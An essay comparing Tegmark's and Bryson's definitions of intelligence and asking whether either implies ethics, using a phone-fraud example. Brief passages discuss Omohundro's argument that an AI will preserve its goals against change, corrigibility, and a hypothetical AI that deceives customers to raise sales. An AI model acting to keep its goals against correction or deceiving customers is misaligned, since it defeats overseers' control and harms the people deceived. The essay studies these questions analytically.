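# Tegmark's and Bryson's definitions of intelligence, and whether either contains ethics

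## What are the two definitions, and what would it mean for one to contain ethics?

Intelligence usually means whatever makes people, many animals and some machines good at learning, reasoning and coping with new problems. No definition of it is universally accepted. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy, taken from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to call any one of them objectively correct.

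The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, a book for general readers about the future of AI, defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals" (the goal-achievement definition). The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as "the capacity to do the right thing at the right time" (the right-action definition). Bryson's wording sounds more moral than Tegmark's, but that doesn't settle whether either definition implies anything about acting morally. The question matters because people often hope that a cleverer person or machine will also be morally better.

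Tegmark presents his definition as "the way I'm going to use the word throughout this book". He describes a panel of leading AI researchers who argued at length about what intelligence means and never agreed. He wants a definition broad enough to cover kinds of intelligence that don't exist yet. Similar wording had appeared in a 2006 definition by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", which Legg and Hutter list.

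Bryson's chapter introduces AI to readers concerned with law and regulation, and she wants a plain definition of intelligence that demystifies the subject. She calls hers "exceedingly well-established" and credits it to *Animal Intelligence*, an 1882 book by the naturalist George John Romanes. She then explains it as the ability to respond to the opportunities and challenges that a context presents.

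Tegmark and Bryson did not write their definitions in response to each other. Tegmark published his three years before Bryson's chapter, and Bryson draws hers from Victorian zoology.

### Reporting a use and stipulating one

A lexicographer reports how people use a word. The 2006 *Compact Oxford English Dictionary* defines intelligence as "The ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills", and if English speakers do not use the word that way, the entry is wrong. A stipulation cannot be wrong in this way, because its author is announcing a use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) illustrates this with an invented word, "raimex", which it stipulates to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. We can then be certain from the definition alone that raimexes are rational.

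There is also a middle way, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. It keeps the uses of a word that matter for some purpose and drops the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from set theory, where mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Under this definition, x is a member of a member of the pair, which isn't part of the ordinary idea of a pair. Mathematicians accept this oddity because two pairs are still identical exactly when they have the same components in the same order, which is the only property they need pairs to have.

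Both definitions of intelligence are closest to explication. Tegmark states how he will use the word, but he also argues that his definition covers problem solving, learning and the Oxford dictionary's entry, which he would have no reason to do if he were simply coining a term. Bryson adopts hers "for the purpose of this introduction" but also appeals to its history. That appeal is a factual claim, and Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions gives it only partial support. Her wording doesn't appear in the collection, which they admit is incomplete, but several entries come close, such as David Poole's, on which an intelligent agent does what is "appropriate for its circumstances and its goal".

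The objection that some unpleasant but capable person "isn't what we mean by intelligent" is therefore weak against either author. A mismatch with ordinary usage counts heavily against a definition that reports how people use a word, but much less against an explication.

A definition can't improve anybody's behaviour either. If someone defined intelligence as skill plus kindness, every intelligent being would be kind by definition, but swindlers would behave as before, and people would need another word for their skill. A definition does determine what follows from applying the term, so whether either of these two contains ethics depends on what follows from calling something intelligent under it. For Bryson's definition, this immediately raises the question of what "right" means, since the word has several meanings.

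### Normative standards and moral ones

A normative standard is any standard by which something can go better or worse, and it need not be a moral one. A player who makes the wrong move in chess has done nothing immoral. Similarly, a burglar's key to someone else's front door is the right key if it opens the lock, even though the burglar is wrong to use it.

Moral standards are one kind of normative standard. Philosophers dispute which standards count as moral, but roughly, a moral standard concerns how agents ought to treat others, and it applies whether or not following it gets them what they want. For example, people ought not to be cruel even if they don't care about cruelty, whereas they can ignore the rules of chess if they don't want to play.

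Both definitions are plainly normative, since an agent can succeed or fail at accomplishing a goal, and can do the right thing or the wrong one. But a normative standard need not be a moral one, as the older definitions in Legg and Hutter show. The engineer James Albus wrote that an intelligent system acts "appropriately", by which he meant in whatever way raises the probability of success. The psychologist Cyril Burt explicitly excluded morality, calling intelligence a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral". Another psychologist, George Stoddard, included "social value" among the marks of intelligent activity. This is closer to ethics, but what a society values can still be immoral.

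Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that intelligence is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that, like health, both describes and evaluates. This seems right, and it establishes that intelligence is normative, but not yet that the evaluation is a moral one. Calling a forgery "skilful" also describes and evaluates it, without implying that it is morally good.

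### Final and instrumental goals

Success is measured against a goal, which can be final, meaning an agent pursues it for its own sake, or instrumental, meaning the agent pursues it as a means to something else. In Tegmark's example, you ask a robotic assistant with no goals of its own to cook the perfect Italian dinner. The robot adopts your goal and breaks it into smaller, instrumental ones, such as finding recipes, working out the way to the supermarket, paying the cashier and grating the Parmesan. The dinner is the robot's top goal, but it may be instrumental for you if you want to impress your boss, so whether a goal is final depends on who has it and why.

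Olle Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hallmark of intelligence as skill at working out which instrumental goals will efficiently serve a given final goal. Thinking critically about the final goal is a different activity, and disagreements about intelligence and ethics are very often about whether intelligence includes it.

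Ethics applies to the means people choose as well as to their final goals. Someone who wants a comfortable old age has an innocent final goal, but may still rob people to pay for it. A forum post, *ACI 9 What is Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction between ends and means when it splits "the right thing" into what to do and how to do it. The distinction is useful, but both parts can raise moral questions.

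### Three tests of ethical content

A definition of intelligence has ethical content if meeting it guarantees something about acting morally or grasping moral reasons. Two of the questions below test for this directly. The other, about hidden values, tests for something looser that people easily mistake for ethical content.

1. The conduct test: does meeting the definition guarantee moral action?
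2. The understanding test: does meeting it require an understanding of moral reasons?
3. The hidden-values test: does the definition favour some values without saying so?

The conduct test is strict because of the word "guarantee". A definition fails the test if even one possible agent meets it and behaves badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates definitions that have no actual counterexamples from definitions that have no possible ones, and the same distinction applies here. Even if every clever person alive happened to be honest, their honesty would not follow from any definition of cleverness.

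Real people can serve as such counterexamples, but only if they are chosen carefully. Stuart Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* argues that high intelligence is no reason to presume an artificial agent will be moral. It points out that the ethics of brilliant scientists have been "all over the map", with Robert Oppenheimer on the political left and John von Neumann on the right. This is evidence that brilliance does not produce agreement, but poor evidence that brilliant people can be wicked, since two decent people can vote differently. The conduct test requires a case in which nearly everyone accepts that the agent acted wrongly.

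The understanding test concerns what an agent grasps, regardless of how it acts. An agent grasps a moral reason when it sees that harm to somebody counts against an action. This differs from predicting that other people will be angry, which a person could become very good at while finding the anger arbitrary. Understanding and good conduct can also each occur without the other. A guide dog keeps its owner out of traffic with no idea why the owner's life matters, and a moral philosopher may explain exactly why cheating is wrong and then cheat. A definition could therefore pass either of these tests and fail the other.

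The hidden-values test examines the people who write and use the definition rather than the agent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues searched definitions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities in all areas, for choices that the definers had not defended. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone who adopts that standard ranks paid work above other kinds. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find a less visible choice in what they call the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent happens to have. Intelligence could instead be defined to include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. They argue that builders who leave this ability out help bring about machines that pursue their designers' goals and cannot question them.

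They have a good point about the people who define intelligence, but agents can meet a definition without sharing the values that guided its choice. A system could, for example, outperform everyone at economically valuable work and value nothing, or value something dreadful. Also, if intelligence is a thick concept, every definition of it will favour some values, so a yes on this test won't distinguish Tegmark's definition from Bryson's. It is more useful to ask which values each definition favours, and how openly.

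### The confidence trickster

A confidence trickster sets out to empty a pensioner's savings account. He reads in the local paper that her husband has died. He waits until Friday afternoon, when her bank branch is about to close for the weekend, then phones her and claims to be from the bank's fraud team. He tells her that thieves have got into her account and that she must move the money to a safe one at once. When she hesitates, he praises her caution and offers to hold while she looks for her glasses, knowing that the approaching closing time will put pressure on her. The money is in an account he controls by half past four and abroad by Monday, and nobody ever traces him.

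It matters that this trickster gets what he wanted and keeps it. If he ended up in prison, he would have failed by his own standards, and one could call him a fool without bringing in ethics.

The swindler seems to meet the goal-achievement definition easily. If his final goal is an easy life, he has broken it down into instrumental goals (find someone lonely, win her trust, choose the hour, move the money) about as complex as those behind an Italian dinner, and he achieves each one. He could do it again next month, so his success wasn't luck. If he does meet the definition, then the definition fails the conduct test.

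He seems to meet the right-action definition too. His timing was perfect. When she hesitated, patience rather than pressure was the right response, in the sense that a chess move can be right. He had an opportunity and then a challenge that afternoon, both of which Bryson's gloss mentions, and he handled both well.

If "right" means morally right in Bryson's definition, a man who defrauds a widow by telephone has not done the right thing at the right time. But anyone who concludes that he lacks intelligence has to explain how he managed the fraud without it. The conclusion may not follow anyway, because Bryson defines intelligence as a *capacity*, and people don't always use their capacities. He may have been able to do the decent thing and chosen not to.

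The understanding test is no easier to settle. To carry out the fraud, he had to know what the pensioner feared, whom she trusted and how ashamed she would be to tell her children. He surely also knew that she would call it wrong. That may mean he grasped a moral reason and ignored it, or only that he accurately predicted what she would say.

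## What does Tegmark's definition measure, and where does he put ethics?

The confidence trickster accomplished a fairly complex goal, so the goal-achievement definition seems to count him as intelligent. Whether it does depends on how broadly one reads "ability", "complex" and "goal", and Tegmark deliberately reads all three broadly. In *Life 3.0* he says he generally chooses broad definitions, which avoid "anthropocentric bias" and fit machines as well as people. In an interview about the book, he said more bluntly that he hates "carbon chauvinism", the attitude that nothing can be smart unless it consists of cells or carbon atoms.

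This reflects a view that information doesn't depend on its physical form. A document sent to a friend's printer changes from magnetised spots on a disk into electric charges, then radio waves, then marks on paper, but it remains the same document. Tegmark says AI researchers usually think of intelligence in the same way, as a matter of information and computation that doesn't need flesh. The definition would still hold if they were wrong. If only brains can accomplish complex goals, then only brains are intelligent by Tegmark's standard, but that would be a discovery about brains rather than part of what "intelligence" means.

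Tegmark's broad definition counts only what a system can get done, so it can't be used to argue that sympathy and a sense of fairness come with intelligence. Someone who defined intelligence as thinking the way people do could argue this, since most people have both.

### An ability for each goal

Tegmark refuses to put intelligence on a single scale such as IQ. If one program plays only chess and another plays only Go, he thinks the question of which is more intelligent has no sensible answer. He would call a third program more intelligent than both if it were at least as good as they are at every goal and strictly better at one or more. Few pairs of people could be ranked this way. The trickster is better than an honest nurse at getting money out of strangers but worse at finding a vein, so neither is more intelligent than the other by this test.

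Abilities also differ in breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but couldn't have beaten a four-year-old at tic-tac-toe. Tegmark calls this narrow intelligence, and he reserves "general intelligence" for the ability to accomplish virtually any goal, including learning. Those goals presumably include treating people well, so a generally intelligent agent could behave morally if it tried to, but the definition doesn't imply that it will try. Deep Blue counts as intelligent, though only narrowly, so an agent can meet the definition without any grasp of moral reasons.

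Tegmark calls the word "complex" in his definition "deliberately vague". It mainly excludes things that accomplish only trivial goals, such as a mousetrap. He would rather measure how much ability something has than decide where ability begins. Newborns can't speak and radio hosts can, for example, but he sees no point in deciding whether a toddler needs ten words or five hundred to count as able to speak.

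Tegmark's short formula relies on "ability", so on its face it measures power as much as intelligence. The online essay *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* illustrates the problem by imagining that Bill Gates gives somebody ten billion dollars. The recipient can now achieve far more goals but is no cleverer than before. The essay proposes dividing an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. The criticism is fair, but this correction wouldn't add ethics to the definition. The trickster needed only a local newspaper and a telephone, so dividing by resources would improve his score.

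### When does a system have a goal?

The AI pioneer John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The phrase "computational part" excludes the ten billion dollars, because money isn't computation. But the definition leaves open what a goal is, as the AI researcher Rich Sutton pointed out in a 2016 essay. In *Rich Sutton*, his notes on that essay, Matuschak describes Sutton's test case, which is whether a thermostat is trying to keep the house at twenty degrees or is only a switch.

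Sutton takes his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that having a goal depends on the stance an observer takes towards a system. Someone living in a house can best predict what the thermostat will do by thinking of it as wanting a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its mechanism. For Sutton, a goal-seeking system is one that people understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

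Tegmark says a system has a goal if it exhibits goal-oriented behaviour, which he defines as behaviour "more easily explained via its effect than via its cause". By this definition, a heat-seeking missile has the goal of hitting its target, whether or not it has feelings.

Even if goals depend on observers, the facts limit which goals an observer can reasonably attribute to someone. On Friday afternoon the pensioner thinks the man on the phone is trying to protect her savings, and this explains everything he has said so far. If she were right, the money would still be there on Monday, but the account is empty. The goal of stealing the money explains both the call and the empty account, so it is the better explanation, and an observer who knew the facts would have to accept it.

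A system can have a goal in this very thin sense without caring about it, approving of it or being able to say what it is. That is even more reason not to expect anything moral to follow from having one.

Tegmark's definition is harder to apply to people than to missiles. He argues that evolution optimised living things to copy their genes by giving them rules of thumb, which humans experience as feelings such as hunger, lust and compassion. People follow these feelings and ignore the original purpose, for instance when they use contraception. He concludes that human behaviour, strictly speaking, "doesn't have a single well-defined goal at all". Without a single goal to measure a person against, the best way to apply the definition is to take "ability" seriously and ask, for each goal, how well the person could accomplish it if they tried. By this measure, an honest accountant who knows exactly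 how to embezzle has the same ability to do it as one who embezzles.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Tegmark gives no mathematics for his definition. The closest thing to a formal version is in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which starts from the informal idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, an agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result, and receives a dollar if it guessed correctly and nothing if it didn't. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and a designer can represent almost any task by choosing what earns the reward.

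Their measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same kind of history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of environments that count. It contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
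- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, averaged over all the ways things might go. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it, while a long patternless string has high complexity.
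- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.
- Σ (sigma) means "add these up", and Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects to definitions based on reward. If observers score each action by its immediate reward, they overrate greedy agents, such as a child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting for two. If they wait for the final result, they can't tell foresight from luck. Legg and Hutter answer both points with V, which adds up rewards over the whole future. An agent that climbs a playground slide for no immediate reward, in order to enjoy the ride down, therefore scores higher than one that stays at the bottom collecting small rewards.

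V is also an expected value, similar to expected utility in decision theory, so luck in a single case doesn't change it. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. Each "yes" wins a note and each "no" loses it. By the thirteenth round "yes" is clearly the intelligent answer, even though, unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who says it in that round. Similarly, a trickster who happened to phone an off-duty detective would be unlucky but no less intelligent.

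Unlike Tegmark's definition, the formula produces a single number. Legg and Hutter can therefore say that a simple program that learns from rewards in many environments is more intelligent than Deep Blue, which is superb in one. Tegmark can't say this, because Deep Blue is better at chess. No one can calculate the number exactly, because no program can compute K for every case. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave practical tests, which would have to approximate it, for later.

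### Putting the fraud into the sum

A toy version with three environments shows how a crime counts in the sum. Real environments would need programs far longer than three bits, but the arithmetic is the same. In the third environment, the agent earns its reward by persuading the pensioner to leave her savings where they are.

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | Expected reward V | Weight × reward |
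|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a biased coin | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Finding the way through a maze | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Protecting the pensioner's savings | 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.70** |

The third environment could instead give its reward when the savings reach the trickster's account. If its complexity is still 3 and the agent is exactly as good at stealing the money as it was at protecting it, the agent can still expect 0.4. The third row still contributes 1/8 × 0.4 = 0.05, and the total is still 0.70, because the formula has no term for what the agent is rewarded for doing.

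Holding complexity and performance equal may have biased the example. Equal complexity is a fairly harmless assumption, because the two environments contain the same woman, bank and telephone, and differ only in which account triggers the reward. Equal performance is less harmless, because an agent with a firm rule against theft would earn nothing in the altered environment, and its total would fall to 0.65.

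In Legg and Hutter's full measure, E contains both environments and countless others that reward kindness or cruelty. The highest-scoring agent protects or robs the pensioner depending on which the environment rewards. An agent with scruples therefore scores lower, and so does one that is always cruel, because it gets no reward in the environments that reward kindness.

Tegmark's wording doesn't have this result, because he defines intelligence as an ability, and an honest person can be able to steal and never do it. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without using its intelligence, but they set such cases aside because nobody could observe that intelligence. The two definitions would therefore give different results for a scrupulous agent, though neither gives the trickster a lower score for being a thief.

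Legg and Hutter's measure gives no separate credit for moral understanding, just as it gives none for moral conduct. Some critics object that a machine could perform well without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters only to the extent that it affects measurable performance. Two agents that always acted identically would therefore get the same score, even if only one understood any moral reasons.

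### Learning, adopting and retaining goals

Tegmark never meant intelligence to include ethics. The glossary in *Life 3.0* defines ethics separately, as "Principles that govern how we should behave", and he says that he uses "intelligence" in a "completely value-neutral way". He writes that an intelligent person may be very good at helping people or at hurting them. In the interview, he concluded that making a machine really smart isn't enough, and that its builders must also give it goals that lead it to do good. His example of what can go wrong is the autonomous weapon, whose explicit goal is to kill people.

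So ethics comes in with the choice of goals, and then with the engineering needed to get those goals into a machine. In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) divides this engineering into three problems: making AI learn our goals, adopt them, and retain them.

Learning people's goals is hard because they leave so much unsaid. If you ask a self-driving car to get you to the airport as fast as possible, and it takes you literally, you will arrive "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". Researchers hope machines can instead infer goals from behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning. A machine that watches a firefighter carry a baby out of a burning building might conclude that she values his life above her own safety, or that she went in because she was cold. It needs to see many people make many decisions before it can tell which explanation is right.

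A good deal of harm comes from incomprehension, and more intelligent machines should cause less of it. A mousetrap, for example, will snap shut on a person's bare toes because it can't distinguish them from a mouse, and Tegmark says that making machines smarter would solve many problems of this kind. This is probably the largest moral benefit that anyone can expect from intelligence on his account.

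However, people can understand someone's goals without sharing them. Tegmark's example is his readers' least favourite politicians, whose aims they understand but still reject. If a machine is rapidly improving itself, he thinks people may have only a short time to instil goals in it, after it becomes bright enough to understand them and before it becomes powerful enough to refuse. Some researchers are therefore trying to build machines that let people switch them off and change their goals, a property they call corrigibility.

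An AI might seem likely to retain its goals without outside help. The physicist and AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI will try to preserve its ultimate goals, whatever they are, because it would be less likely to achieve them if it lost them. Tegmark draws a parallel with humans, few of whom would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill their loved ones.

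He doubts that this settles it, because a machine that learns more about the world may find that its goal makes no sense. For example, a machine told to maximise the number of human souls that reach heaven might discover that there are no souls. He also asks the reader to imagine being a robot built by ants to help with their anthills, but far cleverer than the ants. He suspects that the reader would not spend their life on anthills, and he sees hints that more intelligent beings change their goals more readily.

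This does not imply that intelligence leads to better goals. The robot that loses interest in anthills may take up mathematics, or it may flood the anthill to build a dam. Tegmark doubts whether goals stay fixed, but that does not rule out what Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

Solving all three problems wouldn't guarantee a moral machine. If the trickster bought an AI that learned his goals, adopted them and kept them, it would be perfectly aligned with him, and the town's pensioners would be worse off than ever. Whether the machine is moral depends on whose goals "our goals" are. Tegmark raised this issue himself while taking questions on the ethics of AI in *Discussion Panel* (Wilson and Tegmark, 2017). He called it "a very ethical question" and said it was too important to leave to "computer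 geeks like myself", since it affects everybody.

Tegmark also looked to people for the limits on AI in a statement on 27 February 2026, responding to an ultimatum from the US Department of War. He said that safety and basic rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and called on lawmakers to write popular red lines into law. The statement was about who should set the limits, not what intelligence is.

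### Do "complex" and "goal" carry values of their own?

Tegmark's claim to be value-neutral can be challenged, since people who call a goal complex because they find it hard are building a human point of view into his definition. Chen discusses a similar definition, intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems, and finds "complex" its weakest point, because the same task can be complex for one person and easy for another, and people differ from machines even more. Tegmark's own examples support Chen's point. Multiplying 314,159 by 271,828 feels much harder than recognising a friend in a photograph, yet computers mastered arithmetic decades before they could recognise faces.

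Legg and Hutter partly avoid this problem by measuring complexity with computer programs, but they admit that choosing a different reference computer can change which of two agents scores higher. The word "goal" has a similar problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' complaint about treating intelligence as a mere means applies directly to Tegmark, because an agent earns no credit under his definition for asking whether its goal is worth having.

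Even if all of this is true, these values would be moral only if they favoured good goals over bad goals that are equally hard to achieve, and no plausible measure of complexity does that. For example, persuading a frightened woman to move her savings to a safe account takes much the same skill as persuading her to move them to a thief's. Behaving well may often be more complex than behaving badly, since a decent person has more people's interests to consider. But running a police state is also complex, and the ability to do it well would count fully as intelligence under Tegmark's definition.

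Chen also raises a case that seems to challenge this reply. She imagines an AI that achieves high sales by deceiving customers, unaware of the consequences and of the ethical questions involved, and asks whether we can reasonably call it highly intelligent. Tegmark could agree that we can't, because an agent that doesn't know what its lies lead to will do badly at many other goals, such as keeping its customers or staying out of court. But he would be faulting the AI for its ignorance, not its dishonesty. If it learned all the consequences and kept lying just as profitably, he would have no grounds for rating its intelligence lower. The same is true of the trickster, who knew what the pensioner would find on Monday.

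## What does Bryson's definition claim, and where does she put ethics?

Bryson calls an agent intelligent if it can respond well to whatever its situation presents. Her definition doesn't mention goals, whereas Tegmark's starts from something an agent could accomplish. Bryson (2019), in *The past decade and future of AI's Impact on Society*, adds a clause limiting the definition to situations where carrying on as before would turn out worse. She then lists the three capacities this requires: perceiving contexts for action, acting, and associating contexts with actions.

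A thermostat has all three. It detects when the room falls below twenty degrees, it can switch on the boiler, and its wiring connects the two. Doing nothing would be worse, because the house would get cold. Bryson says that thermostats are intelligent, as are plants, which respond to the direction of light. She reserves the word "cognitive" for systems that can modify their own intelligence by learning new contexts, new actions or new links between them, and she admits that this is closer to what people usually mean by "intelligent".

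Bryson's own examples suggest that by "right" she means something much weaker than "morally right". A thermostat does the right thing at the right time, but it doesn't understand why people dislike being cold, and it has no moral character. If "right" meant morally right, Bryson would be crediting the thermostat with moral conduct.

The clause about doing nothing is also useful because it excludes objects such as boulders. Without it, someone could argue that a boulder does the right thing because it never does the wrong thing. But sometimes the clever response is to do nothing, as when a doctor recognises a rash that will clear up by itself and prescribes nothing. Bryson could reply that the doctor still has the capacity to act when needed. Her 2020 chapter omits the clause.

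### Why timing is part of the definition

Bryson treats intelligence as a special case of computation, which she describes as "the physical transformation of information". Computation takes time, space and energy, whether a brain or a computer does it. She concludes that "no one is really ever that smart" because nobody can think of everything.

The 2019 chapter shows how quickly possible plans multiply. An agent with 100 possible actions has 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible two-step plans. By the same arithmetic, it has a million three-step plans and 10²⁰ ten-step plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about three thousand years to check all the ten-step plans.

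Two computers can nearly halve the time a task takes, but never quite, because splitting the task and recombining the results adds work. They also take up twice the space and draw twice the power while they run. If one computer needs ten hours and ten units of energy, two might need five and a quarter hours and ten and a half units in total.

An agent therefore has to act before it has considered most of its options, and it can find a good answer too late. A driver who works out how to avoid a lorry only after hitting it has not done the right thing. Legg and Hutter's formula treats an agent as a rule for choosing actions and ignores how long the agent takes to apply it, so an agent that took a century over each move could still score highly.

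Bryson argues that much of intelligence is reusing the results of earlier computation, since nobody can work everything out on the spot. Evolution preserves some of these results in bodies, and culture passes on others. The trickster, for example, probably didn't invent the fake call from the bank's fraud team. Other thieves had already learned that it works, which is partly why he could answer the pensioner within seconds when she hesitated.

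Reusing people's knowledge creates a moral problem, because their prejudices come with it. Bryson's example is that most programmers are men, so a program that learns from employment records or ordinary word use will learn to expect programmers to be male. People have at least implicitly agreed that this expectation is sexist and that they want the proportions to change, but Bryson says machine learning "cannot by itself" discover this agreement from such data. A wider range of text would also include objections to sexism, so a program trained on it might well learn that the agreement exists, but that isn't the same as understanding why the expectation is unfair.

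### What Romanes wrote

Bryson credits her definition to the Victorian naturalist Romanes, but his *Animal Intelligence* defines "reason or intelligence" differently, as "the faculty which is concerned in the intentional adaptation of means to ends". The words "the right thing at the right time" do not appear in his preface or in the introduction, where he defines his terms. Bryson's 2019 chapter cites a dictionary of animal behaviour from 2000 and adds "attributed to Romanes", so the phrase may be a later paraphrase that reached her through the dictionary.

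Romanes distinguished intelligence from reflex and instinct, which resemble it. Reflex involves no mind. If a man breaks his back and loses all feeling in his legs, his feet will still draw away when someone tickles them. Instinct is conscious but doesn't require the animal to know how its action brings about the result. An intelligent animal does know this, and can use the knowledge in circumstances that are new to it and to its species.

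Nobody can look inside an animal's mind, so Romanes chose learning from individual experience as the outward sign of one. A hungry dog that smells meat and eats it may be acting by reflex. But if the dog has learned to wait for a certain word before eating, Romanes thought we have the same kind of evidence of a mind as we have for another person. He was willing to attribute intelligence even to an oyster if it learned from experience.

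Romanes would not have called a thermostat intelligent. He compared reflexes to a machine that responds the same way whenever an operator touches the same spring, which describes a thermostat well. His test is closer to what Bryson calls "cognitive" than to what she calls "intelligent".

Romanes's definition, from which the right-action definition descends, requires an understanding of which means produce which ends, but doesn't address whether those ends are good. The trickster satisfies it better than any thermostat could, because he chooses each step deliberately, knows how it leads to the next, and adjusts when the pensioner hesitates.

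The history of Bryson's definition supports a non-moral reading, and she cites that history in the definition's favour. The history doesn't prove what she means, because she was free to change what she inherited. The difficulty with "right" also comes from this history. For Romanes, an action succeeds if it serves the animal's end. Bryson leaves out intention, consciousness and ends, so she needs something else to determine which action is right.

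### Ethics as something societies make

Bryson puts ethics outside intelligence, in the arrangements by which people hold one another to account. She writes that "responsibility is not a fact of nature", and she thinks no discovery in biology or computer science could determine where human responsibility has to end. People decide that themselves, and they tend to extend credit and blame to more of the consequences of their actions as they come to recognise them.

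Bryson and Theodorou (2019), in *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, define moral agents and moral patients by how a society treats them. A moral agent is an agent that a society holds responsible for its own actions, and a moral patient is anything a society thinks moral agents have a duty to protect. As evidence, they note that the age at which someone may vote, fight in a war, marry or consent to sex differs between countries and even between states within a country, and that many people have only recently come to see the climate as something to protect. They conclude that ethics is "a social construction", and perhaps the means by which a society constructs itself. For the longer argument, they refer readers to Bryson's 2018 article "Patiency Is Not a Virtue".

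Differences between societies are weaker evidence than this suggests, because they show that people draw many moral lines by agreement, but not that agreement is all there is to ethics. Countries also set different speed limits, but the risk of dying in a crash at a given speed doesn't depend on the law. A moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can accept that the exact age of consent is a convention and still insist that some ages are too young everywhere.

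In Bryson's view, ethics behaves like an equilibrium, a settlement that lasts as long as enough people have reason to keep to it, and laws and treaties give them reasons. She argues that a law works mainly by making clear which acts count as wrong and deterring them with penalties. Her example is the Iran nuclear deal, in which governments negotiated both the forbidden acts and the penalties. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, which shows that such settlements can break down. They can also be unfair. Bryson calls cooperation "almost neutral" because nearly every human project involves it, including some that do great harm to other people.

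For Bryson, "artificial" means that something was made by people, so humans are responsible for it by default. People choose the learning method and the data, and they decide when the system has passed enough tests to be released. They can record each of these decisions, and a court can ask to see the records. Bryson rejects the excuse that modern AI is too complicated to explain, since auditors can hold a company to account without examining its accountants' brains.

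Suppose the trickster buys a program that telephones pensioners and chooses its words better than he does. If the police trace the calls, he can't defend himself by saying that the program chose the words. Bryson would hold him responsible, along with anyone who negligently built or sold it. Punishing the program would be pointless. She points out that a programmer can easily write a program that says "Don't put me in jail!", but can't give it a human's dread of losing years of life and the respect of others. She calls an AI that takes the blame "the ultimate shell company", after the companies that people set up to fail in their place.

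Bryson also separates social motives from intelligence. "No amount of intelligence in itself necessitates social competitiveness", she writes, nor does it necessitate wanting to belong to a group or dominate another one. Humans have these motives because they evolved as social animals. Bryson uses this argument against the fear that intelligent machines will become ambitious, but it also implies that intelligence alone would not make them considerate.

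In the 2019 chapter, Bryson says that in species that survive by social strategies, evolution has made concern for social standing an "inextricable part of an individual's intelligence". That would make human intelligence, at least, partly social, but not necessarily ethical, because caring about one's standing is different from caring about other people. The trickster can care a great deal about what his neighbours think of him and still rob a stranger, as long as they never find out.

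Tegmark and Bryson both keep ethics out of intelligence, but they disagree about what builders should do. Tegmark wants them to give machines good goals. Bryson thinks that "value-aligned" autonomous systems are probably a misguided aim, and that embedding values in a machine isn't enough to make it moral. She prefers machines that carry out their operators' changing intentions and keep a clear record, so that society can govern the operators. She fears that technology which enforces values will help the powerful abuse the weak, and that even a benevolent government could lose control of it to a worse one. But her alternative relies on the law catching bad operators, and some are never caught.

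### Why she leaves consciousness out

Bryson complains that people often complicate the definition of intelligence with sentience, consciousness or intentionality "in order to evade regulation or responsibility". If intelligence includes consciousness, an intelligent machine is something like a person, and people can be blamed for what they do. The company that sold the machine can then blame it when something goes wrong. Bryson's definition rules out this argument because it puts intelligent machines in the same class as thermostats, which no one holds responsible for what they do.

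*Joanna J. BRYSON* (2023), a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), traces this concern to Bryson's doctoral research, when she noticed how much confusion human-like AI caused, and to a 1998 paper, "Just Another Artifact". In an interview with the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, she said she was "totally astounded" by computer scientists who expect one more layer of intelligence to make a machine sentient.

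The plain definition doesn't by itself rule out machine responsibility, though. Someone could agree that thermostats are intelligent and still claim that a particular machine is also conscious and should answer for its own actions. The definition prevents people from inferring consciousness or responsibility from intelligence, which is easy to do when a single word covers them all. To reject the claim that the machine should answer for its actions, Bryson needs her separate argument that penalties can't deter machines, and that argument depends on what people are able to build.

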